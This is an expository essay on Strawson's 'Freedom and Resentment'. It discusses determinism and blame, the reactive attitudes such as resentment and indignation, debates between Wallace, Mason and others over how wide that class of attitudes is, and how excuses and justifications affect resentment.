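# Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment": resentment, forgiveness and the perception of agency

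## The dispute that Strawson's 1962 lecture set out to settle

On 9 May 1962 the Oxford philosopher Peter Frederick Strawson (1919–2006) gave a lecture to the British Academy on free will and moral responsibility. He addressed whether people can deserve blame for what they do if earlier causes fix everything that happens. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) approaches this question through resentment, the emotion an injured person feels towards someone whose action seems to show ill will or disregard for them. Strawson argued that no general theory about the causes of behaviour gives people a reason to abandon that emotion.

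Strawson was an unlikely author for the lecture. He had made his name in 1950 with an article on how phrases such as "the king of France" refer to things, and his book *Individuals* (1959) is about the most general concepts in human thought. Snowdon (2007), in *Peter Frederick Strawson*, a memoir for the Academy, recalls that he used to joke that he would turn to moral philosophy only when his powers were waning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* quotes his later remark that two papers held all he had to say on the subject, which had never gripped him as much as his other fields. The other paper, *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961), has had little influence. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*, rank *Freedom and Resentment* as the most influential paper in current work on moral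 responsibility.

### Blame and determinism

Suppose a man promises to drive a friend to a job interview. On the morning of the interview, he decides he would rather sleep and switches off his phone, so his friend misses it. She blames him, and most people would think she is right to.

Determinism is the thesis that earlier causes fix every event, including every human action. If it is true, the state of the world long before the man's birth, together with the laws of nature, left only one way for that morning to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments that this would make him unfree. According to the first, he acted of his own free will only if he could have done otherwise, and under determinism nobody can do other than he does. According to the second, he acted freely only if he was the ultimate source of his action, and under determinism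 conditions sufficient for the action were in place before he existed. A person might have several options open and still not be the ultimate source of the one he took, so the second argument could remain a problem even if the first were answered.

Incompatibilists hold that moral responsibility cannot exist if determinism is true, while compatibilists hold that it can. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (the term is unrelated to the political doctrine), think that people are responsible and therefore that determinism is false. Others, called hard determinists, accept determinism and conclude that nobody is morally responsible for anything.

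A compatibilist of the 1950s would have pointed out that nobody locked the man in or threatened him. He stayed in bed because he wanted to, and on this view acting freely amounts to no more than that. Many compatibilists also took "He could have got up" to mean that he would have got up if he had chosen to, which can be true even if determinism is. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this translation fails. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father lets her choose between a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, so on the translation she was able to. But she was not able to, because she could not want to. Roderick Chisholm published an objection of this type in 1964, two years after Strawson's lecture.

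Denying determinism creates a different problem. If nothing caused the man's decision, it looks like a chance event, no more his doing than the random swerve of an atom. McKenna and Russell, in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, describe the debate Strawson entered as a dilemma between causal necessity and chance. Libertarians had to describe a freedom that avoided both, and compatibilists found their descriptions unintelligible.

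### The optimist and the pessimist

Strawson calls the two sides "optimists" and "pessimists", which roughly correspond to compatibilists and incompatibilists. The optimist thinks that blame and punishment would still be justified, and the idea of moral responsibility would still apply, if determinism were true. Some optimists even think that these practices and this idea require determinism. The pessimist thinks that if determinism is true, the practices are unjustified and nobody is morally responsible. Strawson's labels also suggest a mood, since many people find the prospect of determinism dispiriting. He also mentions a moral sceptic, who thinks that guilt and blame are confused notions whether or not determinism is true. Strawson says he himself belongs to the party of those who do not know what the thesis of determinism is.

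Strawson's optimist resembles P. H. Nowell-Smith, who published a compatibilist account of responsibility in the journal *Mind* in 1948. C. A. Campbell, a libertarian, answered him there in 1951, and McKenna and Russell treat Campbell's views as particularly representative of the pessimist. In *A Reply to Mr. Nowell-Smith*, an appendix to a later book, Campbell traced nearly all of Nowell-Smith's criticisms to a refusal to give weight to introspection, which Campbell regarded as the central evidence for free will.

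Strawson presents the dispute as a conversation between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist argues that blame and punishment are useful because they regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways. If the friend is angry, for example, the man is more likely to turn up next time. This does not require determinism to be false. The pessimist objects that for blame to be just, the person must be guilty, and that guilt implies responsibility, responsibility implies freedom, and freedom implies that determinism is false. The optimist agrees that blame requires freedom, but only in the negative sense that conditions such as compulsion, insanity or innate incapacity are absent. He also includes ignorance, mistake and accident, though they are not exactly limits on freedom. He says these conditions matter because blame generally does not improve anyone's behaviour when they are present.

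The pessimist concedes that this negative freedom exists and that determinism does not threaten it, but he denies that it is enough. He thinks the man really deserves blame only if he identified his will with his act in some genuinely free way. The optimist replies that people often do decide to act, intend what they do, know what they are doing, and act on the reasons they think they have. He adds that the man who stayed in bed did all of this, and that determinism does not imply otherwise.

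The pessimist asks why freedom in this sense justifies blame. The optimist's only answer is that blaming free people works. Strawson agrees with the pessimist that usefulness is an insufficient basis for blame as people understand it, and also the wrong sort of basis. The example supports him. If the man were emigrating tomorrow and no reproach could affect his conduct or anybody else's, blaming him would be useless, but his friend's complaint against him would be as good as it was. McKenna and Russell report that Campbell had made a related point, that rewards and punishments also influence children and animals, and nobody thinks this makes them morally responsible.

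The pessimist is also shocked, and Strawson thinks we can learn from that shock. Policy, treatment and control are the right concepts for dealing with someone we no longer treat as a party to a relationship. The optimist's account seems to recommend this outlook towards all offenders, and therefore towards everyone, though only the authorities could act on such advice.

### The bargain

Strawson proposes that the optimist admit his account leaves out something vital, and that the pessimist in return give up the claim that only the falsity of determinism could supply it. He argues that the missing element is something both already know about, the web of attitudes and feelings that people have towards those who treat them, or others, well or badly. Desert, guilt and justice get their meaning from these attitudes, and blame and punishment express them. As Strawson puts it, "Our practices do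 not merely exploit our natures, they express them." Usefulness still matters in his account, because people who find that a form of punishment lacks the effects they expected may have good reason to drop it.

Strawson describes what the pessimist gives up as a formal withdrawal, but this understates it, because an incompatibilist who no longer requires determinism to be false has stopped being an incompatibilist. He ends by saying that the optimist's view is right once radically modified, and he dismisses the "obscure and panicky metaphysics of libertarianism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly counts the lecture as a defence of compatibilism. Campbell could fairly have complained that he got a better description of blame but not the assurance he had asked for, that anyone ever deserves it.

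### Starting from the injured party

People can punish or morally condemn with some detachment, as when a judge sentences a stranger or a newspaper reader condemns one. Strawson sets these practices aside at first and turns to people who deal with each other directly, where one person injures another or shows them kindness. He lists the reactions of the person affected as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness, love and hurt feelings. In the example, he would begin with the friend waiting on the pavement and leave rules about promising for later.

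Strawson gives a tactical reason for this choice: fewer philosophers were arguing about this subject, so the issue might be easier to settle there, and a settlement might then help with punishment. Someone who starts from penal policy can also easily overlook how much people mind what others' actions show about their attitudes, the "quality of will" on which Strawson's account of resentment depends. Pamela Hieronymi illustrates this with Justice Holmes's remark that even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked. The dog, she suggests in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, may simply be registering whether it has to fight or run, whereas people care about their standing with the other person. McKenna and Russell call the change of method a naturalistic turn because Strawson spends little time analysing the words "freedom" and "responsibility" and a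 good deal describing what people do when they hold someone responsible.

Strawson needs to connect resentment back to moral blame, and he does so through indignation, which he treats as resentment on behalf of others. He holds that humans would keep or lose the capacity for both together. De Mesel and Cuypers think the two differ in more than whose injury is at stake. On their reading, resentment can rest on a purely personal demand, as when someone resents another for not loving him, while indignation rests on a demand that a community sanctions and under which its members acknowledge obligations of their own. If they are right, a conclusion about resentment does not automatically apply to moral blame. Strawson does, however, argue the moral case separately, along parallel lines.

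### Natural, useful and fitting

An emotion is natural if people are prone to it because of their make-up and their life with others. It is useful if having or showing it does some good. It is fitting if its object has the features that the emotion presents it as having. Resentment presents the man as having disregarded his friend, so it is fitting if he did.

Anger can be natural or useful without being fitting, and it can be fitting without being useful. Suppose he was lying unconscious in a hospital that morning. The friend's anger before she hears of this is natural, but it doesn't fit, because he never disregarded her. Or suppose he did roll over and go back to sleep, and has since died. Resentment may still fit him, although it no longer does anyone any good. A manager's rage at an innocent mistake might be useful because it keeps the whole office careful for a month, but it still wouldn't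 be fitting.

Much of the misunderstanding in the dispute arises because the optimist defends blame as useful, while the pessimist wants to know whether it is fitting, which he puts in terms of desert. Strawson replies largely that the attitudes in question are "essentially natural human reactions". A pessimist may well feel that this misses his point, since a natural reaction can still be wrong about its object, as fear of harmless spiders is.

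Strawson's own wording runs two of the questions together when he describes the conditions in which these attitudes seem "natural or reasonable or appropriate". He distinguishes those conditions from the attitudes' general causes, which hardly concern him, and from what life without the attitudes would be like, which concerns him most. He is also rude about any philosopher who appeals to an "intuition of fittingness" to get from metaphysical freedom to blame. But he needs and uses fittingness in the ordinary sense. Many of the pleas he discusses dissolve resentment by showing that the offender bore no ill will, and so that the resentment does not fit. He objects to the demand to justify the whole framework of such attitudes from outside, as one might justify a single case of resentment within it.

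### What Strawson claimed

Strawson claims that resentment, gratitude and forgiveness respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another, that the notions of desert and responsibility depend on such attitudes, and that determinism gives no reason to abandon them. He neither states nor denies that resentment presupposes the offender's ability to do otherwise. "He couldn't help it" appears only among the pleas, where it needs support from particulars such as "He was pushed" or "They left him no alternative". McKenna and Russell find it curious that he passed over a phrase his contemporaries were arguing about, and think his turn away from conceptual analysis is probably part of the reason. They add that McKenna and T. M. Scanlon have suggested that he did mean to address the topic. Strawson conceded a version of the claim only in the 1990s. That version concerned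 moral judgement and used a sense of "could have done otherwise" that is compatible with determinism.

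## What resentment and the other reactive attitudes respond to

Strawson gives the example of someone treading on a man's hand. She may have done it by accident while trying to help him, or because she didn't care about his hand or wanted to hurt him. The pain may be just as acute either way, but Strawson observes that the man will generally feel "a kind and degree of resentment" at contempt or malice that he would not feel about an accident. His resentment therefore cannot simply be a reaction to pain. It depends on the attitude towards him that he sees in what she did, or, in Strawson's terms, on the quality of her will.

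Gratitude works the same way. If a neighbour clears the snow from a widow's path because he wishes her well, she has reason to be grateful to him. If he was only making room for his van, and would have been sorry to learn that he had helped her, her path is just as clear but she has nothing to thank him for. Strawson adds that the attitude can be nearly the whole of the benefit, as with good manners, or of the injury, as with deliberate rudeness or "studied indifference". A man who deliberately ignores a former friend at a party, for example, harms him only through the attitude he shows.

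Indifference alone does not produce resentment, though. A woman doesn't resent most people for being indifferent to her birthday, but she may well resent her husband if he forgets it and doesn't care that he forgot. Strawson explains that people demand some degree of goodwill or regard from one another, depending on their relationship. They demand a good deal from lovers, friends and family, and something from colleagues. Even from strangers they demand at least the absence of active ill will or indifferent disregard. Michelle Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, illustrates this with a passenger on a crowded bus who steps on a woman's toe to beat her to the last seat. Mason then asks the reader to imagine that the passenger is the woman's spouse. Her toe hurts no more than before, but she had counted on more regard from a spouse.

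Resentment has two components, a perceived quality of will and a disappointed demand for regard. The resentful person need not have stated the demand or even thought it. Strawson writes that "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes", which makes the account look circular, since it explains resentment by a demand and the demand by a readiness to resent. I think the circle is harmless, because the readiness is a standing condition while the resentment is an episode, and we can say that the demand is for regard without mentioning resentment.

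A person resents someone for an action when she takes it to have injured or slighted her and to show ill will or disregard towards her, and feels this, with some hostility, as a failure to give her the regard she demands. The hostility can be limited. Strawson describes a partial and temporary withdrawal of goodwill, in proportion to the injury and to how far the offender's will was behind it.

### Resentment and its neighbours

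Several other states often accompany resentment, but each can occur without it. For example, a person whose hand is accidentally trodden on can feel pain without resentment. A person can also feel resentment without pain, for instance towards someone who threw a stone at him and missed.

Frustration requires only that something blocks what a person wants. A driver is frustrated when a fallen tree blocks his road home, but he has nobody to resent unless he thinks, say, that the landowner knew the tree was rotten and couldn't be bothered to cut it down.

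Disappointment requires a hope. Suppose a singer hopes her brother will come to her concert, but he is a nurse, his ward is short-staffed that night, and he rings to say he is sorry. She is disappointed but has no complaint against him. Unrequited love is a harder case. De Mesel and Cuypers discuss Carlsson's example of Scarlett O'Hara in *Gone with the Wind*, whose resentment, according to Carlsson, refers only to a private experience of pain or disappointment. Carlsson thinks Strawson's theory has no room for resentment that isn't moral blame, but De Mesel and Cuypers reply that it has. On their account, a resentful lover, unlike a disappointed one, has demanded the love, even if she had little or no right to it.

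A person who fears something sees it as a threat, and a threat need not involve disregard. If a man with an infectious disease warns a visitor to stay on the far side of the room, she may fear him, but he has treated her considerately. She may also resent a cousin who cheated her years ago but is now too frail to harm anyone. According to Strawson, we can fear a person we regard purely as a thing to be managed, but we cannot resent him.

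A person can hate someone without having a grievance against them. A violinist may hate a rival for her talent while admitting that she has always been kind to him, in which case she has nothing to apologise for. A daughter may resent her father for missing her wedding and still love him. Resentment can turn into hatred, but it differs from hatred in involving a complaint that the other person could in principle answer.

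The English clergyman Joseph Butler's sermon *Upon Resentment* (1726) distinguishes bare, sudden anger from settled, deliberate anger, though Butler calls both "resentment". Sudden anger is often mere instinct. Hurt or opposition can set it off without any thought of wrong, and infants and animals feel it too. Deliberate anger is directed at injury, which Butler distinguishes from mere harm, and reason can provoke it only by representing some injustice. A man who hits his head on a low beam and curses it feels sudden anger. If he learns that his landlord lowered the beam out of spite, he can feel deliberate anger, and only this is resentment in Strawson's sense. Despite Butler's labels, speed does not reliably distinguish the two kinds, because someone can resent an insult the moment he hears it.

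Butler also ties deliberate anger more closely to morality than Strawson does. Butler thinks it responds to injustice, whereas Strawson's examples of what people resent include contempt and coldness that may break no moral rule.

### Three families of attitude

Strawson sorts the reactive attitudes into three kinds. The personal ones, such as resentment and gratitude, respond to how others treat oneself. Indignation and moral disapproval respond to how others treat third parties. The self-reactive attitudes, such as guilt, remorse, compunction, shame and the sense of obligation, respond to one's own conduct towards others. If a woman treads contemptuously on a man's hand, he may feel resentment, a bystander who sees it may feel indignation, and she may later feel guilt.

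Hieronymi describes a reactive attitude as x's reaction to the quality of y's will towards z, a formula that De Mesel and Cuypers quote in order to dispute. The reaction is impersonal when all three are different people, as with indignation. It is personal when x and z are the same person, and self-reactive when x and y are the same.

Hieronymi's formula is tidy, but it excludes something Strawson explicitly allows, that "one can feel indignation on one's own account". The distinction De Mesel and Cuypers draw between personal demands and those a community sanctions allows for this. A person who says "Don't do that to me" speaks as the injured individual, while one who says "We don't do that to others" speaks as a member of a group with shared rules. The same victim may feel both resentment and indignation. A parent may feel resentment when someone treads on their child's hand, because the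 parent's own interests are involved. Guilt divides in the same way, into moral guilt about breaking a shared rule and non-moral guilt about failing a purely personal ideal. This distinction seems to me to fit ordinary life better than Hieronymi's formula, though it leaves many cases mixed or indeterminate.

Strawson originally reserved the word "moral" for attitudes that people can feel on behalf of others. Mason reports that in 1980 Strawson acknowledged this was too restrictive. An insult is just as wrong when it is aimed at oneself, so it is hard to see why a bystander's reaction should count as moral but the victim's should not.

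He also thinks the three families depend on one another. To show this, he imagines a man who strongly resents any slight to himself but is never indignant when others suffer the same. Strawson calls him "a kind of moral solipsist", a solipsist being someone who believes that only his own mind exists. Suppose this man also fully accepts other people's claims on him, and feels guilty when he fails them. Then he must see himself as the only person with a general claim to human regard and the only person on whom everybody else has such a claim. Strawson doubts that such a man is even conceivable.

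The argument is about capacities, and it would fail as a claim about every occasion, since people resent slights to themselves all the time that they would ignore if a stranger suffered them. Nor does Strawson present it as a proof. He says the attitudes are connected "not merely logically" but "humanly", through human nature and life in communities. He even leaves room for someone who has one family fully developed without a trace of another, but says that such a person would be far below or far above common humanity, "a moral idiot or a saint". (The saint is presumably someone who demands everything of himself and resents nobody.)

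I think the solipsist is so odd because he cannot say what about him entitles him to regard. If it is only that he is a person whom others can hurt, the same is true of everyone else. This argument works well for the basic regard that people expect even from strangers, but less well for demands that were personal from the start. A woman who resents her sister for not confiding in her need not think that sisters in general should confide in each other. So Strawson's conclusion that the personal and impersonal attitudes "stand or lapse together" is more secure for resentment over a lack of basic regard than for resentment in general.

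### How wide the class is

Strawson's list of personal reactive attitudes includes resentment, gratitude, love, forgiveness and hurt feelings, and he describes a "whole continuum" of others. R. Jay Wallace, who developed Strawson's ideas in his 1994 book *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*, thinks this list is far too inclusive. Russell (2013), a critic, gives the fullest account here of Wallace's reasons in *Responsibility, Naturalism, and "The Morality System"*.

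Wallace defines the reactive attitudes by their link to expectations. On his account, to hold someone to an expectation is to feel a reactive attitude if the person violates it, or to believe that feeling one would be appropriate. The only central cases are resentment, indignation and guilt. They count as moral when moral reasons support the expectation, which is then an obligation. Resentment of a breach of etiquette, for example, is not moral. Wallace excludes friendship, sympathy and most love because they have no such link to expectations. He thinks shame, gratitude and admiration can be moral sentiments without being reactive attitudes.

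Wallace still holds the core of this view thirty years later. In a draft chapter, *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, Wallace (2024) describes resentment, indignation and guilt as "angry disapprobation" at the violation of obligations that people owe to particular others. In his view, such anger disposes people to protest and to ask the offender to account for what he did, but it need not include a wish to make the offender suffer.

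The narrow definition has the clear advantage of identifying what the reactive attitudes have in common and explaining why they go with blame. Russell objects that it makes responsibility lopsided. If reactive attitudes arise only when someone breaks an obligation, gratitude for a generous act is no part of holding anyone responsible, although people praise and reward others for good deeds much as they blame and punish them for bad ones. Wallace replies that no particular positive emotion seems to go with holding someone responsible for a worthy action. Russell finds this unconvincing because gratitude and admiration are obvious candidates, and I agree.

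In *Reactive Attitudes and Second-Personal Address*, Mason defends the wide class and tries to say what unites it. She proposes that a reactive attitude is an emotion towards a person in response to their conduct or character, but only insofar as these show goodwill, affection or esteem, or else ill will, indifference or malevolence, towards oneself or those one cares about. Love and hurt feelings qualify, as do some forms of contempt and pride, which Strawson did not list. Mere distaste for someone's manners, like a spectator's distaste for an ugly building, does not qualify.

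Mason also disputes the assumption that every reactive attitude makes a demand. Stephen Darwall, who also builds on Strawson, holds that moral reactive attitudes address demands to their targets and presuppose the authority to make them. Mason accepts that resentment often works like this, but argues that other attitudes appeal to a person to live up to an ideal. For example, a husband might be hurt that his wife no longer looks up when he comes into the room. He would sound ridiculous if he accused her of violating an obligation to look up, but his hurt is still about her attitude towards him, which is what Strawson cared about.

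Part of this dispute is about what the class is for, since a theory of moral blame can leave out the hurt feelings that a description of how much people matter to one another must include. But the dispute also matters for Strawson's claim that humans could not live without the reactive attitudes, which is much easier to believe of the wide class than of the narrow one. Strawson treats a life without these attitudes as one in which people view each other only as things to manage or treat. If Wallace is right, people could give up resentment, indignation and guilt and still have love and friendship, and whole societies could rely on shame instead.

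The two sides also disagree about whether resentment, which both count as a reactive attitude, is a response to ill will or to a broken obligation. Suppose a manager recommends an employee for a post abroad because he deserves it, but privately hopes he will be miserable there. He gets everything he is owed, yet he will probably resent her if he finds out what she hoped, which favours Strawson. Wallace could answer that people also owe it to each other not to wish them ill, but that would be an obligation of regard, which leaves little difference between the two accounts.

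The effect of luck on resentment seems to support Wallace's view. Suppose two drivers glance at their phones for the same few seconds, and one of them hits a cyclist. The cyclist will resent that driver far more than anyone will resent the other, although both showed the same disregard. Wallace lists this sensitivity to outcomes among the things an account based on quality of will must explain, along with people's reluctance to blame where nobody broke an actual requirement. Strawson has a partial answer, since he says that resentment varies with the size of the injury as well as with the will behind it, but he doesn't explain why it should.

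Jonathan Bennett tried to define the class of reactive attitudes in a 1980 essay on Strawson, and later declared the attempt a failure. In the revised version, *Accountability (II)* (2008), he explains that he had hoped displaying his failures would induce Strawson to do better, but Strawson replied that the lack of a strict definition did not seem to him to matter. Bennett left his attempts out of the new version because he thought they had little intrinsic interest, and wrote that he would define "reactive" if he could, instead of resorting to examples. Mason reports that Strawson indirectly endorsed one idea from the 1980 essay, that reactive attitudes are directed at people seen as "morally expressive", and so at the whole person.

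Strawson's indifference to defining the reactive attitudes is reasonable when he discusses resentment and gratitude, because nobody doubts that both belong to the class. It is less reasonable when he makes claims about the whole class, such as the claim that nobody could live without it.

### Belief, perception and mistake

Strawson writes that people's reactions to one another "depend upon, or involve" their beliefs about others' attitudes. The two verbs leave open whether the belief is part of the resentment or only its usual cause. Some philosophers, including Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, have suggested that emotions are judgements. On that view, the man's resentment of the woman who trod on his hand is his judgement that she wronged him.

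Mason rejects this. She says a rational person's belief that someone has wronged her might reliably cause resentment, but the resentment is a further state with its own feeling. Bennett's view supports hers. He holds that even where resentment is appropriate, it is not mandatory, and whether a person feels it depends partly on temperament and mood. A man who knows that someone trod on his hand out of contempt can shrug it off without overlooking anything. He has the belief but not the resentment, so the two are different.

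It is harder to decide whether resentment must at least include the belief that someone has disregarded us. Suppose the woman left waiting on the pavement now knows that the friend who had promised to drive her was lying unconscious in hospital, but for an hour she still can't help resenting him. If resentment includes the belief that he disregarded her, then either she believes both that he did and that he didn't, or what she feels is no longer resentment. Neither description seems right. Mason instead treats an emotion as an appraisal of what something means for a person's concerns. A fearful person appraises something as a threat, and a resentful person appraises someone as having violated a standard. An appraisal can survive a contrary belief, just as a stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

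On this account the woman in the example holds no false belief, but her resentment is still mistaken, in the sense that it doesn't fit. A headache can't be mistaken in this way, because having one doesn't involve seeing anyone as having done anything. The belief and appraisal accounts differ on whether the woman is contradicting herself, but on both accounts her resentment is open to correction.

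Someone who feels resentment can be wrong about either of its two components, the other person's will or the demand. The woman whose friend was in hospital is wrong about his will. Wallace describes a boss who yells at his staff and throws plates of half-eaten hamburger at the wall over trouble he brought on himself. The staff may well be indifferent to his mood, and he may have noticed this, but he is wrong to think that they have failed to give him something he could rightly demand.

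There is less agreement about this second kind of mistake. John Deigh, whom Mason cites, argues that judgements about what is right or owed are neither part of the reactive attitudes nor implied by them. If so, a person can resent someone without judging that he broke a norm, and it becomes unclear what is mistaken about the boss's resentment, however badly the boss behaves. On Wallace's view, the resentment is mistaken because the staff violated no obligation. De Mesel and Cuypers describe an intermediate case, in which a man personally demands that his younger companion open the restaurant door for him, although no group they belong to has such a rule. If she doesn't open it, he may be right that she doesn't care about his ideal of courtesy. Whether his resentment is mistaken then depends on whether a demand can be legitimate when it rests only on his own ideal.

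## Excuses: pleas that show no ill will was there

The woman on the pavement learns that her resentment was a mistake when she hears that her friend was lying unconscious in hospital. Strawson lists other remarks that might soften or remove the resentment a person would normally feel when someone injures them. They include "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized" and "He didn't know", as well as "He couldn't help it" when something like "He was pushed" or "It was the only way" supports it. Commentators call these pleas excuses.

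Strawson admits that these excuses differ in important ways, but he cares more about what they have in common. In each case, the agent may have had the regard that the victim demands, even though he caused the injury. He didn't know he was causing it, or he lost his balance because somebody pushed him, or he caused it reluctantly and had good enough reasons. Resentment of this particular injury is therefore out of place, but the agent remains a person whom others can resent or thank for what he does. If a colleague deletes a file by mistake, her excuse doesn't make it inappropriate to resent her for a later insult. "He's only a child" is a different kind of plea, because it changes how people see the agent himself.

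On Strawson's view, someone with an excuse is a fully responsible agent who is not fully, or not at all, responsible for the particular injury. These claims are consistent, just as someone can be a competent driver and not have been driving when the car hit the wall. Strawson adds in a footnote that the agent's attitude may not always be exactly the one we demand, as long as it isn't one we forbid. An excuse can therefore succeed by ruling out ill will, without showing much good will.

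Philosophers also disagree about whether "He couldn't help it" excuses people because they lacked alternatives. In *Taking the Straight Path*, De Mesel (2022) follows this dispute into Strawson's later work.

### One injury and five pleas

Suppose a man is resting on a mountain path with one hand on the ground, and another hiker steps on his hand and breaks his finger. Each row of the table gives a different explanation for this same injury.

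| Plea | What happened | What it shows about her will | Resentment it removes | What she may still owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | She was stepping carefully over him when a stone rolled under her boot. | She was trying to avoid his hand. | All of it | An apology and help with the finger |
| Ignorance | His hand was under a groundsheet, and she didn't know. | She had no intention of treading on anyone. | All of it, unless she ought to have checked | An apology and help |
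| Physical force | Someone shoved her from behind. | Nothing, because she did not choose to step there. | All resentment of her, but none of the person who shoved her | The help that any passer-by would owe |
| Necessity | A child was sliding towards the edge, and she could reach him only by treading on the hand. | She cared about the hand, but rightly put the child first. | All of it, if there was no gentler way | An explanation, help and perhaps the doctor's bill |
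| Threat | A third hiker said he would break her finger unless she broke the man's. | She chose to hurt him, but only to protect herself. | Some or most of it, depending on the threat | An apology and help, though the man who threatened her owes more |

The last column has entries even where no resentment remains. If the excuse is complete, the injured man has nothing to forgive, but his finger is still broken. If the hiker walks on without a word after her accident, he has a new reason to resent her, because she is showing indifference to his pain.

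Tannenbaum, in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, argues that people can be morally responsible for a harm without doing wrong or deserving blame. Clarke, in *Accounting for Failure*, describes Tannenbaum as holding that someone who blamelessly fails to meet an obligation may have to make amends, and that it can be appropriate for her to feel bad. Tannenbaum thinks this feeling is neither guilt nor mere regret, and that it has no name.

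### Excuse and justification

The hiker who saved the child has a justification, because she did the right thing and should do it again. Someone with an excuse admits that she was not justified but denies that she deserves the usual blame, which is why Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, calls an excuse "second best". Lawyers make the same distinction. H2O's *Duress*, a chapter of an open legal casebook, classes necessity as a justification and duress (acting under a threat) as an excuse.

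Strawson's list mixes justifications and excuses. "It was the only way" will often justify an action, while "He hadn't realized" will usually excuse one. Strawson can group them because neither the rescuer nor the hiker who didn't know about the hand showed the man any disregard, so the man has no ground for resenting either. But the difference affects what other people may do. A bystander who understood the situation should have let the rescuer through but stopped the other hiker before she reached the groundsheet.

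Excuses are hard to keep separate from justifications. *Excuse, justification and collapse* (2024) considers whether any excuse could be recast as a justification, which would make the conduct permissible, and finds little prospect of decisively blocking this move within morality. *Being Fully Excused* raises a similar difficulty with Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, who must choose between three drugs. One would relieve her patient's condition without curing it. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which. Many philosophers conclude that she ought to give the first drug, even though another would in fact be better, and that what people ought to do therefore depends on the information they have. If that is right, the hiker who could not have known about the hand did nothing impermissible, so there is no wrong for her ignorance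 to excuse.

### Wallace on choice and obligation

Wallace accepts this result in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). In passages that Sliwa quotes and criticises in *The Power of Excuses*, he argues that a person with an excuse "did not really violate the moral obligations we accept", because obligations govern choices. The rule against treading on people's hands forbids treading on a hand as a result of choosing to do so. The hiker who was shoved made no choice, and the hiker who stepped on the groundsheet chose to step there but not to tread on a hand. Anyone who blamed either of them would be relying on the false belief that she had broken the rule.

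Wallace treats threats in the same way. The threatened hiker did choose to break the man's finger, but her choice was to break it rather than lose the use of her own. She has an excuse unless morality prohibits that choice.

This explanation does not depend on whether the person lacked alternatives. The hiker who stepped on the groundsheet could easily have walked round it, yet she is excused just as fully as the one who was shoved. Neither chose to hurt anyone. This brings Wallace close to Strawson, since Wallace also says that moral expectations are primarily about the attitudes people express in action. The main difference is that Wallace looks for a choice that breaches an obligation, while Strawson looks for ill will or disregard.

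Sliwa objects that Wallace counts too much as an excuse. Suppose a murderer drugs a man, wraps the man's fingers round a gun and pulls the trigger. The drugged man has not killed anyone, so he doesn't need an excuse. Wallace could accept this with little change to his view, because it affects only what we call the plea.

Sliwa's objection about justification is more damaging. If a villain threatens to kill a woman's child unless she compliments his hideous sweater, her lie is justified. But suppose the police intimidate a witness into giving false testimony, and an innocent person goes to prison. The harm she is threatened with is serious, but less serious than years in prison. Sliwa thinks she acts wrongly but may still have an excuse. Wallace's account seems to rule this out, because it implies that the witness has done nothing wrong if her choice was permissible and has no excuse if it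 wasn't. Tiredness raises the same problem. A father who snaps at his daughter after a sleepless night has done something he shouldn't, but his tiredness still gives him some excuse.

On Sliwa's own account, an excuse shows that a wrong action does not reflect the lack of a morally adequate intention at the time. The excuse changes how others may respond to the agent, but she is still responsible for what she did. This helps explain why someone with a good excuse should apologise. Wallace could answer that people have a separate obligation to help those they hurt, but that would explain the apology less easily than the help.

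Sliwa also gives an example that counts against Strawson. A man whose co-worker has been goading him loses his temper and pours coffee into the co-worker's lap, wanting to scald him. The provocation may partly excuse the man, although he plainly bears ill will at that moment. A defender of Strawson can say that the outburst shows less ill will than it would have unprovoked, but not that it shows none.

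### The friend who forgets

A woman gives a friend her job application to post on his way to work. He cares about her and intends to post it, but he starts thinking about a meeting and finds the envelope in his bag two days after the deadline. Few people in her position would accept "I forgot" as a complete excuse, even though it seems to be the same kind of plea as "He hadn't realized".

Clarke thinks they would be right not to. In his view, "I forgot" and "I wasn't paying attention" can rule out malice, but they are not excuses. He discusses a father who means to take his baby to a child-care centre, drives his usual route to work instead, and leaves her in the car on a scorching day. He also describes a driver who has just solved a problem at work and misses a stop sign on an unfamiliar road, killing someone in another car. Clarke stipulates that neither of them cares too little about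 other people's safety. They fail to act on what they care about, although doing so was well within their abilities and nothing prevented it. He argues that guilt and anger are fitting in such cases, which means that blame does not always require an objectionable quality of will. (He excludes mere clumsiness, such as dropping a vase while trying to hold on to it.)

Matthew Talbert, who defends a quality-of-will requirement, suspects that people blame in these cases because they are too quick to see disrespect behind a harm. Clarke answers with three studies that Samuel Murray and colleagues published in 2019. Participants read about someone who forgot to do what he had promised, and the researchers varied how much he cared about doing it. Even when he cared a great deal, average ratings of fault, blame, guilt and responsibility were generally well above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.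 In the third study, his level of care made no significant difference to judgements of fault and blame. Participants also reported his level of care correctly, so they had not mistaken him for someone indifferent. This is good evidence against Talbert's explanation, but weaker evidence about resentment, because Clarke reports no questions about it and people can think a friend is to blame without resenting him.

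Angela Smith offers a different defence. She considers a lifeguard who carelessly falls asleep on duty and fails to help a struggling swimmer. The lifeguard didn't choose to ignore the swimmer, but Smith argues that such omissions can at least sometimes reflect a person's judgements about what matters. If the friend with the envelope has never forgotten a football match, his lapse may show something about his priorities. This defence won't cover every case, though. Nothing suggests that the father in Clarke's example, which comes from Gary Watson, cares too little about his baby.

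A better reply draws on Strawson's own wording. People demand the "manifestation" of goodwill, and the woman wanted her friend to post the letter. He felt affection for her but did not post it, so she may resent him somewhat, though much less than if he had thrown it away. Strangers usually owe one another less, but on the road they owe one another attention, and the driver failed to give it.

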